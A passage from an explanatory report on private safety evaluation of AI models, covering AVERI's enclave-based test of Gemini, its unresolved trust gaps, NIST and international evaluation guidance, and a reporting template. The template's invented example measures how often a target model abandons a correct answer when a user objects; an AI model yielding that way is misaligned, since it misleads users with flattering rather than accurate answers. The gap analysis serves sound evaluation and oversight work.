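AVERI decrypted the answers, and its staff graded them outside the enclave. The technical report doesn't name a judge model or give the number of prompts or a measure of agreement between graders. According to MLCommons, AILuminate's usual grader is a tuned ensemble of safety evaluation models, but the report doesn't say whether AVERI's staff used it. Sending the answers to a commercial judge would have exposed the test to another company, after all the work done to hide it from Google.

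MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) adds that AVERI gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and a small quantitative part. Nobody published a safety score for Gemini. The pilot is therefore evidence that two organisations can run such a test, but the public learned nothing from it about how safe the model is. AVERI took no payment for the work, though it accepts API credits from Google DeepMind and other developers.

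#### What remains unsolved

Trask and colleagues are open about the gaps:

- **Unchecked code.** Rebuilding Gemini's software from open-source parts alone would have taken too much work. Some of Google's code therefore stayed outside the approved list, and AVERI couldn't inspect it. AVERI knew this and accepted it.
- **Software that outsiders can't rebuild.** The enclave's operating system is open source, but each build includes private signing keys, so nobody else can reproduce the exact version and compare hashes.
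- **Google's place in the attestation.** Google's own services sign and verify the report on what the enclave is running.
- **Human effort.** Legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing. The report puts the extra computing at less than 5%, a figure it takes from NVIDIA's measurements.
- **Size.** The pilot used a single graphics processor. The largest models need many, and the partners have yet to extend the method to them.

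The unchecked code is the most serious gap, since the approved list was supposed to guarantee that hidden code can't leak the prompts. An enclave also protects its users only if the cloud provider and the chip's manufacturer don't collude against them. Google was both the cloud provider and the model's owner. AVERI still had to trust Google on several points, though less than with an ordinary API call, where the prompts arrive in readable form. Using another company's cloud would reduce how much AVERI had to trust Google.

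An evaluator who can't see the weights also needs some assurance that they belong to the model customers use. An easy check would be to send the same harmless prompts to the enclave and the public API and compare the answers.

Enclaves could also make published results easier to verify. *Attestable Audits* (2025), an earlier project, uses such hardware both to keep data secret and to prove which software ran. If an evaluator published hashes of the items and the judge prompt beforehand, a signed record from the enclave could link a score to exactly those files.

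### What official guidance asks for

The main American guidance, NIST's draft AI 800-2, is voluntary. NIST released it on January 30, 2026 and opened it for comments until March 31. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents the draft, which covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results.

In July, a network of nine countries and the European Union built on that draft in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Its advice includes the following:

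- Define what the test should measure before running it.
- Compare automated scores with human judgments on a representative sample.
- Check the grader for bias, and use the same grader and rubric for every target.
- Keep questions, answers or both private to reduce contamination.
- Record each change to the procedure, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

The document mainly covers tests of ability that someone else has built. It excludes tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, such as tests for flattery, although the same checks make sense for them. It also notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to be reproducible. Evaluators who keep their test items private may have to meet that requirement by letting an auditor rerun the test.

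NIST's AI 800-3 proposes calculating the margin of error with statistical models called generalised linear mixed models. When NIST tried them on results from 22 leading language models, they in many cases gave a more precise estimate of the uncertainty than current techniques.

### A one-page reporting template

The right-hand column describes an invented test of how often a target gives up a correct answer when the user objects. A real report would use full version names instead of letters.

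| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Result, margin of error and number of items | Target P gave up a correct answer in 30% of conversations (±6.4 points, 200 items) |
| Target's exact version, dates, settings and number of variants tested | P, version of October 12, 2026; API, November 3 to 5; default settings; one variant |
| Exact version and settings of every other model, and any relation to the target | Scenario writers V and W, simulated user U, judge J; none related to P |
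| Judging framework | Prompt, rubric and parser published; scores from 1 to 10, with 7 or more counted; no unreadable replies |
| Result with at least one other judge on the same transcripts | Judge K: 34%; 13 verdicts flipped to "gave up" and 5 the other way; P and Q kept their order |
| Result with another simulated user | User T, same 200 items: 33% |
| Agreement with people, and sample size | Two people labelled 100 of P's conversations; J missed 4 of 30 bad ones and flagged 5 of 70 good ones; kappa 0.79; corrected rate 29% |
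| Origin, date and checking of the items | V and W drafted them in October 2026; an expert checked 60 and found one faulty |
| Everyone who has seen the items | The evaluator's staff, the expert, and the developers of V, W, P and Q; U, T, J and K ran on the evaluator's computers |
| What is public now, and what will be later | All scores and 20 items drawn at random, now retired; hashes of the other 180, with their text to follow in November 2027 |
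| Changes during development | Judge prompt revised twice on pilot data, before the main run |
| Funding and conflicts of interest | No money from any developer; P's developer saw the results a week before publication |
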